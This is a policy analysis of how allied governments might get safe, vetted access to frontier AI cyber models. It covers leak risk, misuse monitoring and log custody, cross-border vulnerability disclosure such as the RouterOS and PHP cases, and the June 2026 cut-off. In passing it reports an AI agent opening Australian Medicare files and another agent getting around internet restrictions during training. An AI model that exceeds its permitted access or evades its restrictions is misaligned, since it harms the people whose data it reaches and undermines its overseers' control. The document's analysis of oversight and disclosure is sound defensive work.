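| Small water utility | Low-maturity critical actor | None of its own; a security firm uses the model | The utility's written consent to each test |

The national cyber agency is the strongest applicant, but OpenAI's standard terms may not cover some of its main work. Its analysts can test a hospital's network if the hospital explicitly agrees, but OpenAI also limits Daybreak to internal work and excludes "externally offered security services". Helping hospitals is a large part of a national agency's work, so the agency should get written confirmation that examining another public body's systems counts as internal work. Without it, the agency could breach the terms.

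It should also separate its users by task. An analyst who sorts vulnerability reports doesn't need to write exploits, so Blue is usually enough. The research team can have Red on separate computers, with its own keys and a named supervisor. If the law allows a minister to transfer staff or equipment from the agency to an intelligence service, the agreement should require the agency to report any such transfer and suspend those users.

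The grid operator has a stronger case for receiving help than for using the model directly. If its team is small, it may be unable to check the model's findings, and a wrong change to control equipment could cut off power. It could first use the model on its email and billing computers, then on a test copy of its control equipment. OpenAI recommends isolated test environments and human review for this kind of work. The operator's ownership also matters, because anyone who can read the findings could use them to plan an attack on the grid.

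Even this would be difficult for the small utility. The security firm should be the approved user, and the utility should sign a document listing the systems, the dates and the people who may see the results. An ordinary Daybreak account doesn't allow the firm to do this work for customers. OpenAI directs firms with customers to its Daybreak Partner Program, while Anthropic requires a separate application for external use. In September OpenAI also planned to extend its subsidised access to partner countries, although Help Net Security's *OpenAI is putting $1 billion behind Daybreak for defenders* points out that the promised $1 billion is credit for OpenAI's products. The utility would also need people to make the repairs.

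Hiring a security firm solves the utility's staffing problem but concentrates the risk, because one firm might hold the consent forms, network diagrams and details of unrepaired flaws for fifty utilities. The provider should therefore vet the firm as strictly as it would vet a national agency and require it to keep each client's data separate.

### Some access will leak

Even careful vetting can't keep every account safe. Suppose that each approved organisation has an independent 0.5% chance of leaking access in a given year, through a stolen key, a dishonest employee or a careless contractor. The chance of at least one leak among *n* organisations is

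1 − 0.995^*n*

This gives 22% for 50 organisations and 63% for 200, roughly the sizes of Glasswing before and after June. With 2,000 organisations, at least one leak a year is almost certain, and the expected number is ten. The 0.5% is an assumption, and a leaked Blue account would be less dangerous than leaked access to Mythos. Still, the problem is hard to solve by vetting. To keep the risk at 22% after growing from 50 organisations to 200, the provider would have to cut each organisation's yearly chance of a leak from 0.5% to about 0.125%.

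The chances of a leak at different organisations are linked because many use the same contractors and login services, so one break-in could expose several. This makes leak-free years more likely than if the chances were independent, but it also means several countries can lose control of their access on the same day. Spies will look for the weakest member of the programme, so the average chance of a leak is a poor guide to the risk.

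There have already been failures, such as the unauthorised use of Mythos through one of Anthropic's vendors. OpenAI has also acknowledged an error in checking individuals for Blue. It corrected a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the affected accounts and told their owners how to reapply. It didn't say that anyone had misused the accounts.

Vetting also describes an applicant only at the time of the check. An honest analyst may later need money, or a new government may put the cyber agency under its intelligence chief. *Asymmetry by Design* suggests repeating the checks regularly or letting access expire when a particular job is finished. A yearly renewal would suit a national agency, which should also have to report any change of leadership, legal powers or main contractor immediately.

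### Limiting the damage

If some accounts will be compromised, the provider has to limit how much a thief can do with one and for how long. If 200 organisations each had the same 0.5% yearly risk, there would be one leak a year on average. Detecting the thief in two days instead of 90 would cut his time with the model by a factor of 45. To reduce average exposure as much by vetting alone, the provider would have to lower each organisation's yearly risk from 0.5% to about 0.01%.

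A thief could obtain a valuable exploit in an afternoon, so the provider needs limits that work from the first request. It could cap the number of jobs a user can run and reserve exploit writing for those who need it. Caps should apply to each person or project as well as to the whole organisation. At NATO's peak level of use, a thief could use 3 billion tokens in a month and add only 1% to the total, but the same amount would stand out in the account of an analyst who normally uses 3 million.

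Requiring users to prove they have authority over a target would prevent some misuse. OpenAI's rules already require permission to test someone else's system, but its onboarding guide doesn't describe a routine check of that permission for each target. A website owner can prove control of the site by publishing a code the provider chooses, and a utility can sign a list of its network addresses. For Red-tier work on a live system, the provider could then block requests against any target that isn't on the list.

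Such a list wouldn't protect software that people can copy. Anyone may study open-source code, and a thief could present stolen private code as his own. The list also wouldn't stop someone from writing an exploit in a test environment and later using it elsewhere. The check is most useful against attacks that the model itself carries out, and less useful against a user who only wants knowledge.

Logs of activity over time can show a pattern that no single request reveals. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) describes an example from OpenAI's Aleah Houze, in which someone asks about a weakness in a company's software. In a separate conversation, the same person asks about remote access or which security tools could detect it. An authorised tester might ask the same questions, so monitoring works better if the provider can compare them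 with the list of approved targets.

Once a provider notices a problem, it has to act quickly without cutting off honest defenders. OpenAI's April plan lists steps including lowering quotas, requiring a new login, moving the user to a lower tier and removing access completely. The provider should normally begin with the user or key involved and move the rest of the organisation to a lower tier only if the problem has spread. OpenAI tells customers that changes to project access can take up to 15 minutes. Removing access doesn't take back exploits that a thief has already copied, so the provider must also warn anyone those exploits could harm.

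Honest users need supervision too, because the model can take actions its user didn't intend. OpenAI encourages Daybreak customers to use a mode in which an automated reviewer checks any action that needs extra permissions before the model takes it. OpenAI also recommends keeping security work away from live systems and the open internet. These precautions should be conditions of Red access for allied agencies, because a mistaken action could damage a system in another country.

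### Who can read the logs

Logs of how a government uses the model are highly sensitive. To search its tax system for flaws, a ministry may have to send the model the source code, a network diagram and a description of how attackers got in before. A provider that kept the requests and answers would have a list of the ministry's weaknesses, including some that haven't been fixed. If it kept such records for twenty allies, they would be a valuable target for any intelligence service.

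American courts could also force a provider to keep or hand over an ally's data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities with a valid legal order can require an American company to hand over data it controls, even if the data are in Europe. In 2025 a judge in a civil copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve ChatGPT outputs that it would otherwise have deleted. According to OpenAI, the order didn't affect business customers with zero data retention, whose prompts and answers the company doesn't keep after processing them. An ally can reduce this risk by making sure that the provider has no readable copy of its data.

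The provider has a serious argument for keeping a log of its own. A state agency can abuse the model as well as use it for defense, and an ally that holds all the evidence can hide the abuse. A thief inside the agency's network might also delete logs kept there.

OpenAI and Anthropic have both changed their approach to data retention during 2026. In April, The Next Web's *OpenAI opens its cybersecurity model to thousands of defenders* reported that users in OpenAI's top tier might have to give up zero retention. In June, Anthropic required customers of its Mythos-class models to let it keep prompts and answers for at least 30 days, or longer if needed for a safety investigation or required by law. In August, it argued that this was essential for detecting attacks spread over many requests, and admitted that customers would dislike it.

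That same month, OpenAI previewed Private Safety Processing, in which software looks for misuse across related requests without showing the content to OpenAI's staff. Customers keep the content on their own systems. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) also describes a version under development in which OpenAI stores the content but only the customer has the keys to decrypt it. If the software finds something suspicious, OpenAI learns only the category and severity, while the customer can read the full alert.

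Anthropic dropped its retention requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1 soon afterwards, following complaints from business customers, according to CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1*. It still requires retention by default for users in its verification programme, who get reduced safeguards, but it grants exemptions. It is also preparing a system to store the data in customer-controlled cloud infrastructure. Competition therefore brought the two companies' retention policies closer together in a few months. Neither company has published the logging terms it gave to NATO or ENISA.

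An ally could choose among three arrangements:

| Arrangement | What the provider can detect | Main danger for the ally |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Provider keeps the logs | Patterns within an account and across customers | Company staff, courts or hackers may see its weaknesses |
| Ally keeps the logs, and an auditor checks them | Type and severity of suspected misuse, plus the auditor's findings | Some information still reaches the provider |
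| Model runs on national or classified systems | Only what the ally reports | The ally has to protect the model itself from theft |

Provider logs are best at detecting an attacker who uses several customers' accounts. They would be acceptable for public code and for a small company that can't monitor its own users, but they are a poor choice for a national agency that handles unpatched flaws in other people's software.

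Customer-held logs solve much, but not all, of this problem. The model has to read a prompt to answer it, so the ally still has to trust the provider's computers during processing. The alerts can also reveal sensitive information, since a sudden series of severe ones from a power company might mean an attacker is inside its network. The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention* pointed out that OpenAI hadn't published the technical details of its system when it announced it. An ally should have its own engineers examine the design before relying on it. The system has since become part of Daybreak's conditions, and OpenAI's onboarding guide says that projects with zero retention generally need it.

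If the provider has only an alert that a ministry may have misused the model, it has to ask that same ministry what happened. An independent auditor with security clearance from the ally could read the relevant logs and tell the provider whether the work was authorised, without passing on the technical details. The auditor would have to be outside the ministry's chain of command, and the provider should be able to suspend access if the ally blocks an audit.

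The auditor also has to know that the log is complete. Each entry could include a digital fingerprint of the one before, so that if someone deletes or changes an entry, the next fingerprint no longer matches. If the agency sends the provider the latest fingerprint every hour, it can't later rewrite the older part of the log without the auditor noticing. The provider learns nothing about the log's content from the fingerprint. Neither this log nor one kept by the provider would catch an agency that uses the model's answers in an attack carried out from a separate computer.

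Running the model on an ally's classified systems protects secrets best but allows the least outside supervision. It also means the ally holds the model's weights. Someone who copies the weights can keep using the model indefinitely, whereas the provider can cancel a stolen login. The ally therefore has to protect the weights against the most capable foreign intelligence services. For models that could do the most harm, *Asymmetry by Design* suggests limiting access to secured terminals inside controlled buildings. It also raises the idea of a model that can do only the defensive task, but warns that the methods for making one need more research.

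For most allied cyber agencies, customer-held logs with an independent audit are probably the best compromise. An agency could run a copy of the model on national systems for the few networks whose secrets can't leave the country. Using a national copy for everything would expose the weights in order to protect a lot of information that isn't secret.

### What the provider owes the ally

Most of the published conditions apply to the customer, but an incident in Australia shows why allies also need promises from the provider. In June 2026 an OpenAI agent, a model that carries out tasks by itself, opened files belonging to Medicare, the country's public health insurance scheme. On 8 July OpenAI publicly named Australia as one of its Trusted Access partners. The Australian government did not receive notice of the incident until September.

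OpenAI may have discovered the access long after it happened, so the dates alone don't show that it knowingly withheld the information. But it was too slow either to detect the access or to report it, and the delay was harmful to Australia either way. Without notice, Australian officials couldn't check whether other files were exposed, close the route the agent had used or decide whether to warn patients.

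An access agreement should therefore set a deadline for the provider to notify allied governments of an incident. The deadline should run from when the provider has good reason to suspect an incident, even if it has not yet established every detail. The EU's NIS2 directive requires operators of essential services to send an early warning within 24 hours of learning of a significant incident and a fuller report within 72 hours. A provider could follow the same schedule.

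The first warning should name the affected system, the approximate time and a contact the government can reach at night. The fuller report should explain what the agent or intruder opened, changed or copied, and whether any of that data is still on the provider's computers. The provider should preserve the evidence until the ally has examined it, then delete the ally's data unless the law requires otherwise. It should notify both the system's owner and the national cyber agency, because other organisations may have the same weakness.

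The duty to notify should cover incidents caused by the provider's own staff, tests or agents, as well as misuse by customers. If an agreement covered only approved accounts, a government might have no right to be told when an agent reached its systems during the provider's own work. The duty should also cover a suspected theft of the ally's account, a court demand for the ally's data if the provider may legally disclose the demand, and any decision to suspend the ally's users. In each case, the ally needs enough information to protect its systems and challenge a mistake.

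## Handling vulnerabilities found across borders

An allied agency that uses a frontier cyber model to find a vulnerability usually can't fix it. The maker may be in another country, and the users in dozens more. For example, CERT Polska studied RouterOS, which is made by the Latvian company MikroTik. More than 122,500 MikroTik devices accepted remote logins from the open internet, with the largest numbers in Brazil, the United States and Indonesia, according to Network World's *MikroTik patches flaws currently being exploited to take over routers*.

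### Who is responsible at each step

A model's output is only a claim that a flaw exists. Getting from that claim to a repaired system takes seven steps, and no single organisation can do them all.

| Step | Who should do it | What can go wrong across borders |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reproduce the flaw | Finder | The finder lacks the equipment or the right to test it |
| Judge its severity | Finder and maker, then each operator for its own network | A flaw that is minor in one country is urgent in another |
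| Identify the maker | Finder | The faulty code comes from a library that a volunteer abroad maintains |
| Disclose it privately | Finder, or a national cyber agency on its behalf | The maker ignores a stranger, or has to tell its own government |
| Write and test the patch | Maker writes it, finder retests it | The patch comes out before the finder has checked it |
| Warn operators | Maker for its customers, each national agency for its own country | Agencies repeat one another's mistakes |
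| Confirm installation | Operator, with the national agency measuring progress | Nobody can order a foreign operator to update |

Within the EU, the NIS2 directive helps with the middle steps by requiring each member state to name a response team that can act as a go-between for finders and makers. These teams are supposed to cooperate on flaws that affect several countries. No similar law covers all the allies, so elsewhere the steps depend on custom and the maker's policy.

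### The RouterOS flaws

CERT Polska's researchers, working with GPT‑5.5‑Cyber and GPT‑5.6 Sol, built an isolated laboratory of MikroTik machines and gave the model background documents and rules for safe testing. The model set up and reset the machines, compared software versions, read internet standards and compiled code, and wrote scripts to test suspected flaws. According to CERT Polska's *Critical vulnerabilities in MikroTik RouterOS are being actively exploited* (2026), one productive method was to treat a protocol as a series of stages and see what happened if the model skipped, repeated or reordered them.

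The researchers chose where to look and checked every result. They reproduced each flaw on a real RouterOS system, ran control tests in which the attack should fail, repeated the attack on a clean machine, and judged how much harm the flaw could do. CERT Polska describes this checking and the preparation of the laboratory and background material as the most laborious part of the project. The model greatly sped up the search but didn't replace that work.

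One flaw was in SSH, the protocol that administrators use to control a router remotely. Normally, the router accepts commands only after the two machines have agreed on encryption keys and the user has logged in. Either machine may ask for new keys along the way. If a visitor asked for them during the login stage, RouterOS began accepting commands without a login. Attackers combined this flaw with a second one, in which a username beginning with a hyphen could change the privileges that the router granted. Together, the two flaws gave an attacker full control without a password. CERT Polska's *MikroTrick* (2026) takes its title from the agency's name for this combination.

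CERT Polska reported its findings to MikroTik privately and planned to publish the details when the patches came out. MikroTik released the patches on 3 September, sooner than the agency expected, and withheld the details to give users time to install the patches. Attackers had been using MikroTrick since at least 2 September.

The patches revealed much of what MikroTik was withholding. CERT Polska compared the old and new versions and noticed a check on usernames unrelated to its own reports. It matched this to log entries that router owners had posted online, and within an hour it had worked out the username flaw and written a demonstration. Other people were also reconstructing the flaws, so CERT Polska published a notice on 5 September, without exploit code.

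CERT Polska had therefore reported at most five of the six flaws before the patch. MikroTik had already fixed the sixth and added a check for an account that the attackers created, so it probably knew something about the attacks. OpenAI and CERT Polska's first notice both credit OpenAI's models with helping to find all six, and MikroTik's *September 2026 vulnerability* (2026) traces all six to the original report. But CERT Polska's later account is more reliable because it explains how the agency found the username flaw.

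### Warnings and a second update

In its first notice, CERT Polska described the three flaws it considered most important and left the rekeying flaw to a separate page. Agencies abroad then focused on the same three. NCSC Ireland listed them in its warning of 7 September, and Canada named them as the ones under attack. The American cyber agency CISA added two of them to its list of exploited flaws on 10 September but didn't add the rekeying flaw until 25 September, according to the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's *Mikrotik security advisory (AV26-887)* (2026).

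This did limited harm, since the same update stopped the attack whichever flaw an operator had read about. But for two weeks, a team searching its logs could have been looking for signs of the wrong flaw. The agencies also disagreed about urgency: Ireland told operators to install the updates with the highest priority, while NCSC-NL's *Kwetsbaarheden verholpen in MikroTik RouterOS* (2026) rated them "normal" priority. Both ratings could be reasonable, because MikroTik's default settings block remote logins from the internet, so the danger depended on how many owners had changed them.

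CERT Polska confirmed that the patches stopped the attacks it had observed. That check couldn't reveal problems with fixes for flaws that nobody was exploiting yet, and one of the fixes was incomplete. That fix concerned forged certificates, which could let an attacker impersonate a server that the router connects to. CERT Polska (2026) acknowledged in its advisory that an outsider, Robert Żegleń, reported the problem. On 6 October MikroTik told users who had updated in September to update again.

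Neither MikroTik nor CERT Polska has published how many routers have the final fix. For the first time, MikroTik sent an alert to users' phones, but it reached only people who had its app. Updating doesn't remove an attacker who is already inside, so CERT Polska also told owners to look for unknown accounts and scripts.

### More flaws than people to fix them

The Polish team dealt with a few flaws in one company's product, while Anthropic has to do the same work for tens of thousands. By June, Anthropic considered verifying, disclosing and patching flaws to be the bottleneck, and the figures since then support this view. The figures come from Anthropic's own scan of open-source software, and Patrick Garrity of the security company VulnCheck compiled them in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (2026) and *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming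 Findings* (2026).

| Open-source flaws | Early September | 2 November | Change |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Found by the model | 26,153 | 37,966 | +11,813 |
| Reported to maintainers, not yet marked as fixed | 2,096 | 4,866 | +2,770 |
| Marked as fixed | 202 | 217 | +15 |

The vulnerabilities counted as found are candidates, and nobody has checked many of them. In October, Anthropic said it had manually reviewed about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidates, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026). It had also sent nearly 5,000 unverified reports to maintainers who had asked for everything in bulk, so even a reported flaw may not be real. By November, Anthropic had marked 1,654 findings as duplicates and withdrawn 419.

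At 15 fixes in two months, maintainers would need over 50 years to clear the 4,866 open reports. That rate is so low that Anthropic's register is probably missing some fixes. In *Glasswing*, Cornelißen (2026) compared VulnCheck's analysis with Anthropic's data and accepted only part of the criticism. The register leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and patch in their own products. Mozilla alone fixed 271 flaws in one version of Firefox, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. The figure of 217 is therefore a poor measure of Glasswing as a whole, but it suggests that open-source projects aren't keeping up.

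A large software company has staff to sort through vulnerability reports. TechTarget's *Red Hat and IBM, Chainguard take on OSS security risk* (2026) points out that some important open-source projects have a few unpaid maintainers or none. A serious flaw takes about two weeks to patch on average, and by May some maintainers had asked Anthropic to slow down. False reports also take up maintainers' time. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data transfer tool curl, received 45 reports from Anthropic and had analysed 34 by early November. He found that 19 weren't vulnerabilities and confirmed six as low severity. These results don't refute Anthropic's claim that 94.2% of its findings are real, because curl is a single, unusually well-examined project.

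Installing patches adds another delay. Gunnar Hellekson of the software company Red Hat told TechTarget that Fortune 500 companies take more than 40 days on average to patch a critical flaw. Attackers can be much quicker. In one case, they began a campaign against hundreds of organisations four days after flaws in PaperCut print servers became public, according to Infor.pl's *Google po raz pierwszy zaobserwował nowy typ ataku z użyciem AI* (2026). In a separate case, Google in November described an AI system that compared old and patched versions of web applications, wrote exploits for the differences and launched them without a person directing each step. Google didn't say how long this took, and noted that such tools often produce exploits that don't work.

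Operators who can't install a patch in time need another defence. For essential systems that can't be patched without disruption, OpenAI advises operators to use other controls and check that those controls work. On a MikroTik router, one such control could be blocking remote logins from outside the operator's own network.

If ten allied agencies all scanned the same open-source libraries and sent in the raw results, they would make the backlog worse. An agency helps more if it sends a few findings it has already reproduced, as CERT Polska did. In a recent ENISA and CERT-EU review, maintainers also confirmed most of the findings they assessed. For a volunteer project, the agency should try to include a tested patch and pay for the maintainer's time.

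### When a government keeps a flaw

Some agencies that find vulnerabilities also use them to spy. The American and British governments have each set up an "equities process" to decide whether to tell a product's maker about a flaw or keep it secret. Under the American rules, published in 2017, officials from intelligence, defence and civilian departments consider how many people use the product, how much harm the flaw could do, how likely others are to find it, what intelligence it could provide and how the decision would affect foreign partners. Each year they review the flaws they have kept secret. Britain's GCHQ published its process in 2018. Both governments favour disclosure by default.

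Outsiders can't easily check how often that preference is followed. The US government reported disclosing 39 vulnerabilities in the 2023 fiscal year, ten of which it had previously decided to keep secret, but it didn't say how many it was still keeping secret.

National reviews also have a gap when one ally tells another about a flaw. Britain generally does not review a flaw itself if the partner that shared it has already put it through a similar process. American rules allow agreements with foreign partners to restrict disclosure. One country's decision to keep a flaw secret can therefore bind another country whose hospitals use the affected product.

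The agencies have serious reasons for keeping some flaws secret. Encryption prevents them from reading messages in transit, so breaking into a phone may be the only way to learn about a planned attack. Russian and Chinese services won't disclose the flaws they hold in return. Disclosure also leaves some users exposed, because a patch shows attackers where the flaw was, and many users won't have installed it yet. If outsiders are unlikely to find the same flaw, keeping it secret adds little risk for defenders. RAND researchers estimated in 2017 that outsiders discover about 5.7% of a stock of secret flaws in a year.

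The last of these arguments was already in dispute before frontier cyber models existed. Another estimate from 2017, by researchers at Harvard, put the yearly rate at 15% to 20%. If the rate stays constant, the chance that someone else finds a given flaw within five years is

1 − (1 − *r*)^5

where *r* is the yearly rate. This gives 25% at RAND's rate and 67% at 20%. AI has probably raised the rate since then. In May, Google reported that criminals had a working exploit, probably written with AI, for a flaw in a web administration tool that its maker didn't yet know about, according to Help Net Security's *Google researchers uncover criminal zero-day exploit likely built with AI* (2026). Each ally that gets a frontier cyber model also becomes more likely to find, and report, a flaw that an American agency is keeping.

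An agency can also have its secret vulnerabilities stolen. The US National Security Agency (NSA) had reportedly used the Windows flaw behind WannaCry for more than five years before thieves published its exploit tool in April 2017. The NSA reportedly warned Microsoft when it learned of the theft, which allowed Microsoft to prepare the patch it released in March 2017.

The case for disclosure is stronger for flaws found through trusted access than for flaws in general. The provider granted that access for defence, and if the agency kept the flaws for spying, other allies would have reason to stop sharing code and findings with it. The agency could still look for flaws with its own tools and use its equities process to decide whether to disclose those.

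### What European law requires of makers

Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required makers to report vulnerabilities that attackers are exploiting in their products. The duty covers most hardware and software sold in the EU, including products from American companies. A maker has 24 hours after learning of the exploitation to send an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notice. It must send a final report within 14 days of a fix becoming available. The reports go to ENISA and a national response team, which normally passes them to its counterparts in other countries where the product is on sale. The maker must also inform affected users.

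MikroTik released its patches eight days before this duty began. If a similar attack happened today, the company would have to warn the Latvian team and ENISA within a day, and other countries might learn sooner which flaws the attackers were using. But the law wouldn't have required MikroTik to report a flaw that CERT Polska had found and nobody had exploited. Nor would it require makers to report most of the flaws in Anthropic's backlog. The duty also applies only to makers, so it doesn't stop an intelligence service from keeping a flaw it found secret.

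Dozens of security experts objected to the reporting plan in 2023, while the EU was still negotiating the law. They feared that governments would collect unpatched flaws that spies could steal or the governments could use themselves. The law now allows a national team to delay passing on a report for security reasons, which reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. In September, attackers broke into the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure, whose volunteers report flaws to the makers of the affected products, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability*. The institute stopped them from getting deeper into its network, and the only loss it described was volunteers' contact details, which are much less valuable to attackers than a store of unpatched flaws would be.

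### When two teams find the same flaw

In October 2026, two teams using different models reported the same critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that about 70% of websites use. According to Sundararajan's *Black October*, the security company Calif used OpenAI's models, and Google's subsidiary Wiz used its own. Both told the PHP Foundation, which could then prepare one fix. If one team had been an intelligence service that wanted to keep the flaws secret, it might not have known that the other was about to report them.

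The plan to keep the details private failed on 21 October, when Dan Lorenc, head of the security company Chainguard, published information before the agreed date. He apologised, but later said attackers were already exploiting the flaw, a claim others disputed. Adevărul's *Culisele breșei din limbajul de programare PHP* reports that agencies in Europe, the United States, Britain, Australia and Canada issued urgent warnings, and that several governments took websites offline as a precaution. Volunteers had to finish the patches in a hurry, and the first release didn't cover older versions of PHP.

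Three months earlier, Chainguard (2026) was promoting Athena, a coalition that pools findings, removes duplicates and warns some security companies before a patch exists. Warning these companies early makes sense because they can use the time to block attacks for many customers at once. But Chainguard's later conduct is a reason to be cautious about relying on any one member's judgement.

### Terms for an allied agreement

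An agreement on allied access should require governments to tell the maker about any flaw they find through the programme. A government that wants to delay disclosure should need a minister's approval and have to give the other members a reason and an end date. Products from hostile countries are the hardest case. Since 2021 China has required makers to report flaws in their products to a ministry within two days, so telling the maker of a Chinese router about a flaw may also reveal it to the Chinese state. Allied governments could first tell their own operators to disconnect or shield the router, then inform the maker.

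Compliance would be difficult to verify. An auditor could compare an agency's logs with its disclosures, but the agency might find the flaw again with another tool and claim that the agreement didn't apply.

The agreement could adopt the disclosure deadlines used by Google's Project Zero research team, which are 90 days for an ordinary flaw and seven for one that attackers are exploiting. A company with paid engineers should normally be able to meet them, but volunteers may not, and publishing the details of an unpatched flaw on day 91 would expose their users to attack. For volunteer projects, the countdown should start only once the finder has supplied a reproducible report and offered help with the patch.

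Before starting a long investigation, an agency should be able to check whether an ally is already working on the same component. A shared register could list the product, the component and a contact person, but not describe the flaw. Even this would be sensitive, because a spy who saw several entries for one product would know where to look. The product's maker is the safest party to combine detailed reports, since it has to see them anyway.

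Only the maker of the vulnerable product and one coordinating agency need the full details at first. Companies that can block an attack for many customers could get them next, if they agree to an embargo and accept that breaking it would end their future access. Most operators can protect themselves with much less information. For example, the owner of a MikroTik router could close the SSH port without learning why. Instructions like that can go to every country, whether or not it has signed the agreement.

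## Keeping allied access dependable

In June 2026 allied organisations learned that they could lose access to an American cyber model within hours because of a dispute that did not involve them. Anthropic switched off Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for everyone after the US government barred foreigners from using them without a licence. When the British prime minister's office asked for an exemption, the White House replied that there was "zero chance", The Next Web reported. An agency that relies on such a model for its defences needs to know how it could lose access and what it could use instead.

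### What allies lost in June

The documented harm was modest. Woodward and Rogoyski write that businesses with the models built into their work had to stop mid-task, usually with no contractual remedy. Customers who reached the models through the big cloud platforms lost them at the same time. But Fable 5 had been public for only three days, so few customers can have depended on it yet, and Anthropic's older models kept working.

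It is less clear how many allied cyber defenders lost access. Clubic's *L'Europe a besoin de l'IA américaine... et c'est justement le problème* reports that about 150 organisations in more than fifteen countries lost Mythos 5. That is also the number of new partners Anthropic announced on 2 June for Mythos Preview, an earlier model that the order didn't cover, so some of them may not have had Mythos 5 yet. The Next Web names ENISA and NATO among the organisations that lost access, but the same article describes ENISA as still negotiating for it a few days earlier.

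Press accounts of the shut-off describe interrupted work, but no case of attackers breaching a hospital or power company because it had lost the model. Such harm could have gone unnoticed, since nobody can report a flaw that a defender failed to find in those weeks.

Most of the reaction was about what a future order might do. At the G7 summit in Évian five days after the order, President Macron warned that if Washington could cut off access overnight, American AI companies would suffer too. India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, shared his concern. Macron called the order "strictly nationalist", but also thought it a "good thing" that American officials recognised the dangers of frontier models, according to Broadband Breakfast's *French President Urges U.S. to Share Cutting-Edge AI* (2026). He promised more money for France's own AI industry in case cooperation failed.

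Within a week, more than 100 American and allied cyber experts signed an open letter asking the US government to lift the restrictions. They argued that cutting off access would slow the people who find and fix flaws. The legal scholar Peter Swire told Scientific American that the United States harms its own security if it weakens its allies' critical infrastructure.

The letter also had critics (SC Media's *100-plus cyber leaders, experts urge feds not to block Fable access*). Zack Korman, who co-founded an AI security start-up, argued that most defenders couldn't have used Mythos because Anthropic had restricted it to Glasswing partners. That is true of Mythos 5 but not of Fable 5, which anyone could use before the order. Davi Ottenheimer, a security veteran who also opposed the order, accused some signatories of playing down hacking abilities that they had earlier presented as a threat.

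The US government had cut off foreign users of American software before the June order. In October 2019, Adobe suspended its services in Venezuela to comply with an American executive order, as the French AI and Digital Council recalls in *Dependence Day?* (2026), a note published three days after the June order. Venezuela was under American sanctions, whereas the June order covered Britain and Canada. The Council sees the June shut-off as a step towards making such cut-offs normal, but it thinks a large or lasting cut-off of ordinary services such as office software and cloud hosting is unlikely.

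### Other ways access could end

A provider may stop running a model it no longer trusts. In September 2026, OpenAI announced a pause after one of its agents got around internet restrictions during training. According to the Press Trust of India, the pause covered training, evaluation and "inference with tool-use" for its most capable models. Inference means running a finished model, so the pause could have included customers' work, but the press described it as a pause in training. It isn't clear that any allied user lost service. OpenAI announced its offer to Ukraine the same week, and Ukraine was using Daybreak by November.

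Access can also become too expensive. Ukraine reportedly gets Daybreak free, and OpenAI supports frontline defenders with credit for its own products. Either arrangement could end if the company's priorities or finances change. Woodward and Rogoyski consider the leading AI companies commercially fragile because they borrow far more than they earn. They expect another firm would probably buy a failing laboratory, but the new owner might charge more or improve the models more slowly.

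A third danger is that the provider runs short of computing power. AI chips are scarce, and a large cross-border attack would raise demand from defenders everywhere at once. A contract that gives an agency access to a model doesn't necessarily entitle it to ten times its usual computing power during an attack. Agencies that expect to need extra capacity should reserve it in advance.

Finally, a political quarrel between Washington and either the ally or the provider could disrupt the ally's access. Anthropic was already in a dispute with the Pentagon when the June order arrived. President Trump later said, after meeting the company's chief executive at the G7, that he no longer considered it a national security threat. That was good news for Anthropic's foreign customers, but it also showed how much their access depended on the company's relationship with the administration.

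### Chokepoints and satellites

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that depending on foreign frontier models is a serious national security risk. They reason that frontier models are becoming an important part of cyber defence, that the governments of the countries that produce them can withdraw them in days, and that attackers will get similar abilities regardless. A country could therefore face AI-assisted attacks just after losing its best tools.

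In 2019, the political scientists Henry Farrell and Abraham Newman described two ways a state can exploit its position at the centre of a global network. It can cut others off, which they call the chokepoint effect, or watch what passes through, which they call the panopticon effect. Their examples included the system banks use to send each other payment messages. With AI, the chokepoint is a handful of models and the cloud services that run them. The United States and China control about 90% of the computing power for frontier AI, and the fifty top-ranked models all come from those two countries.

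The EU also relies on foreign suppliers for over 80% of its technology and 70% of its cloud computing, according to Fortune's *Anthropic shutdown sparks global scramble for sovereign AI* (2026).

A chokepoint loses value when its owner uses it, because customers look for alternatives. Woodward and Rogoyski's best example is satellite navigation. The United States deliberately made the civilian GPS signal less accurate until 2000, and could still deny the service in a crisis after that. Europe and China responded by building their own systems, Galileo and BeiDou, and Russia restored GLONASS, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Europe had been a US ally for decades, but it still paid for its own system because it couldn't be sure of access to GPS.

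The comparison with Galileo supports the claim that promises between allies have limits, but it is a poor guide to what Europe should build. A cheap receiver can use GPS and Galileo together, and a navigation satellite can work for more than a decade. A frontier model falls behind within months, so Europe would have to pay for a rival to Mythos repeatedly. An AI project that took as long as Galileo, which began its first services only in December 2016, would be too late to help with the flaws defenders are trying to fix now.

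Woodward and Rogoyski think that most countries can't train frontier models at the leaders' pace. They concede that much defensive work, such as sorting through logs or deciding which patches to install first, doesn't need the best model. Their case is strongest for work that does, such as finding unknown flaws in a national tax system or proving that an attacker could exploit them.

The June shut-off may prove to be an exception, because American companies earn a growing share of their revenue abroad and will lobby against losing it. Woodward and Rogoyski reply that governments tend to reuse a power once they have shown that it works. One episode isn't enough to show which view is right, but an agency can prepare for another shut-off even if it doesn't think one is likely.

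### What a guarantee could reasonably promise

If the United States promised never to interrupt an ally's access, it would have to leave that access in place even if spies stole the ally's account or a new government used the model against its critics. The least restricted models would also do the most damage in the wrong hands. Exempting allied cyber agencies from interruptions would therefore keep the United States from shutting off the accounts that thieves would most want.

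This is a good argument against an unconditional guarantee. It doesn't justify the June order, which barred thousands of users because of a weakness in the safeguards, not anything they had done. A guarantee could preserve the power to stop misuse and limit the reasons for using that power.

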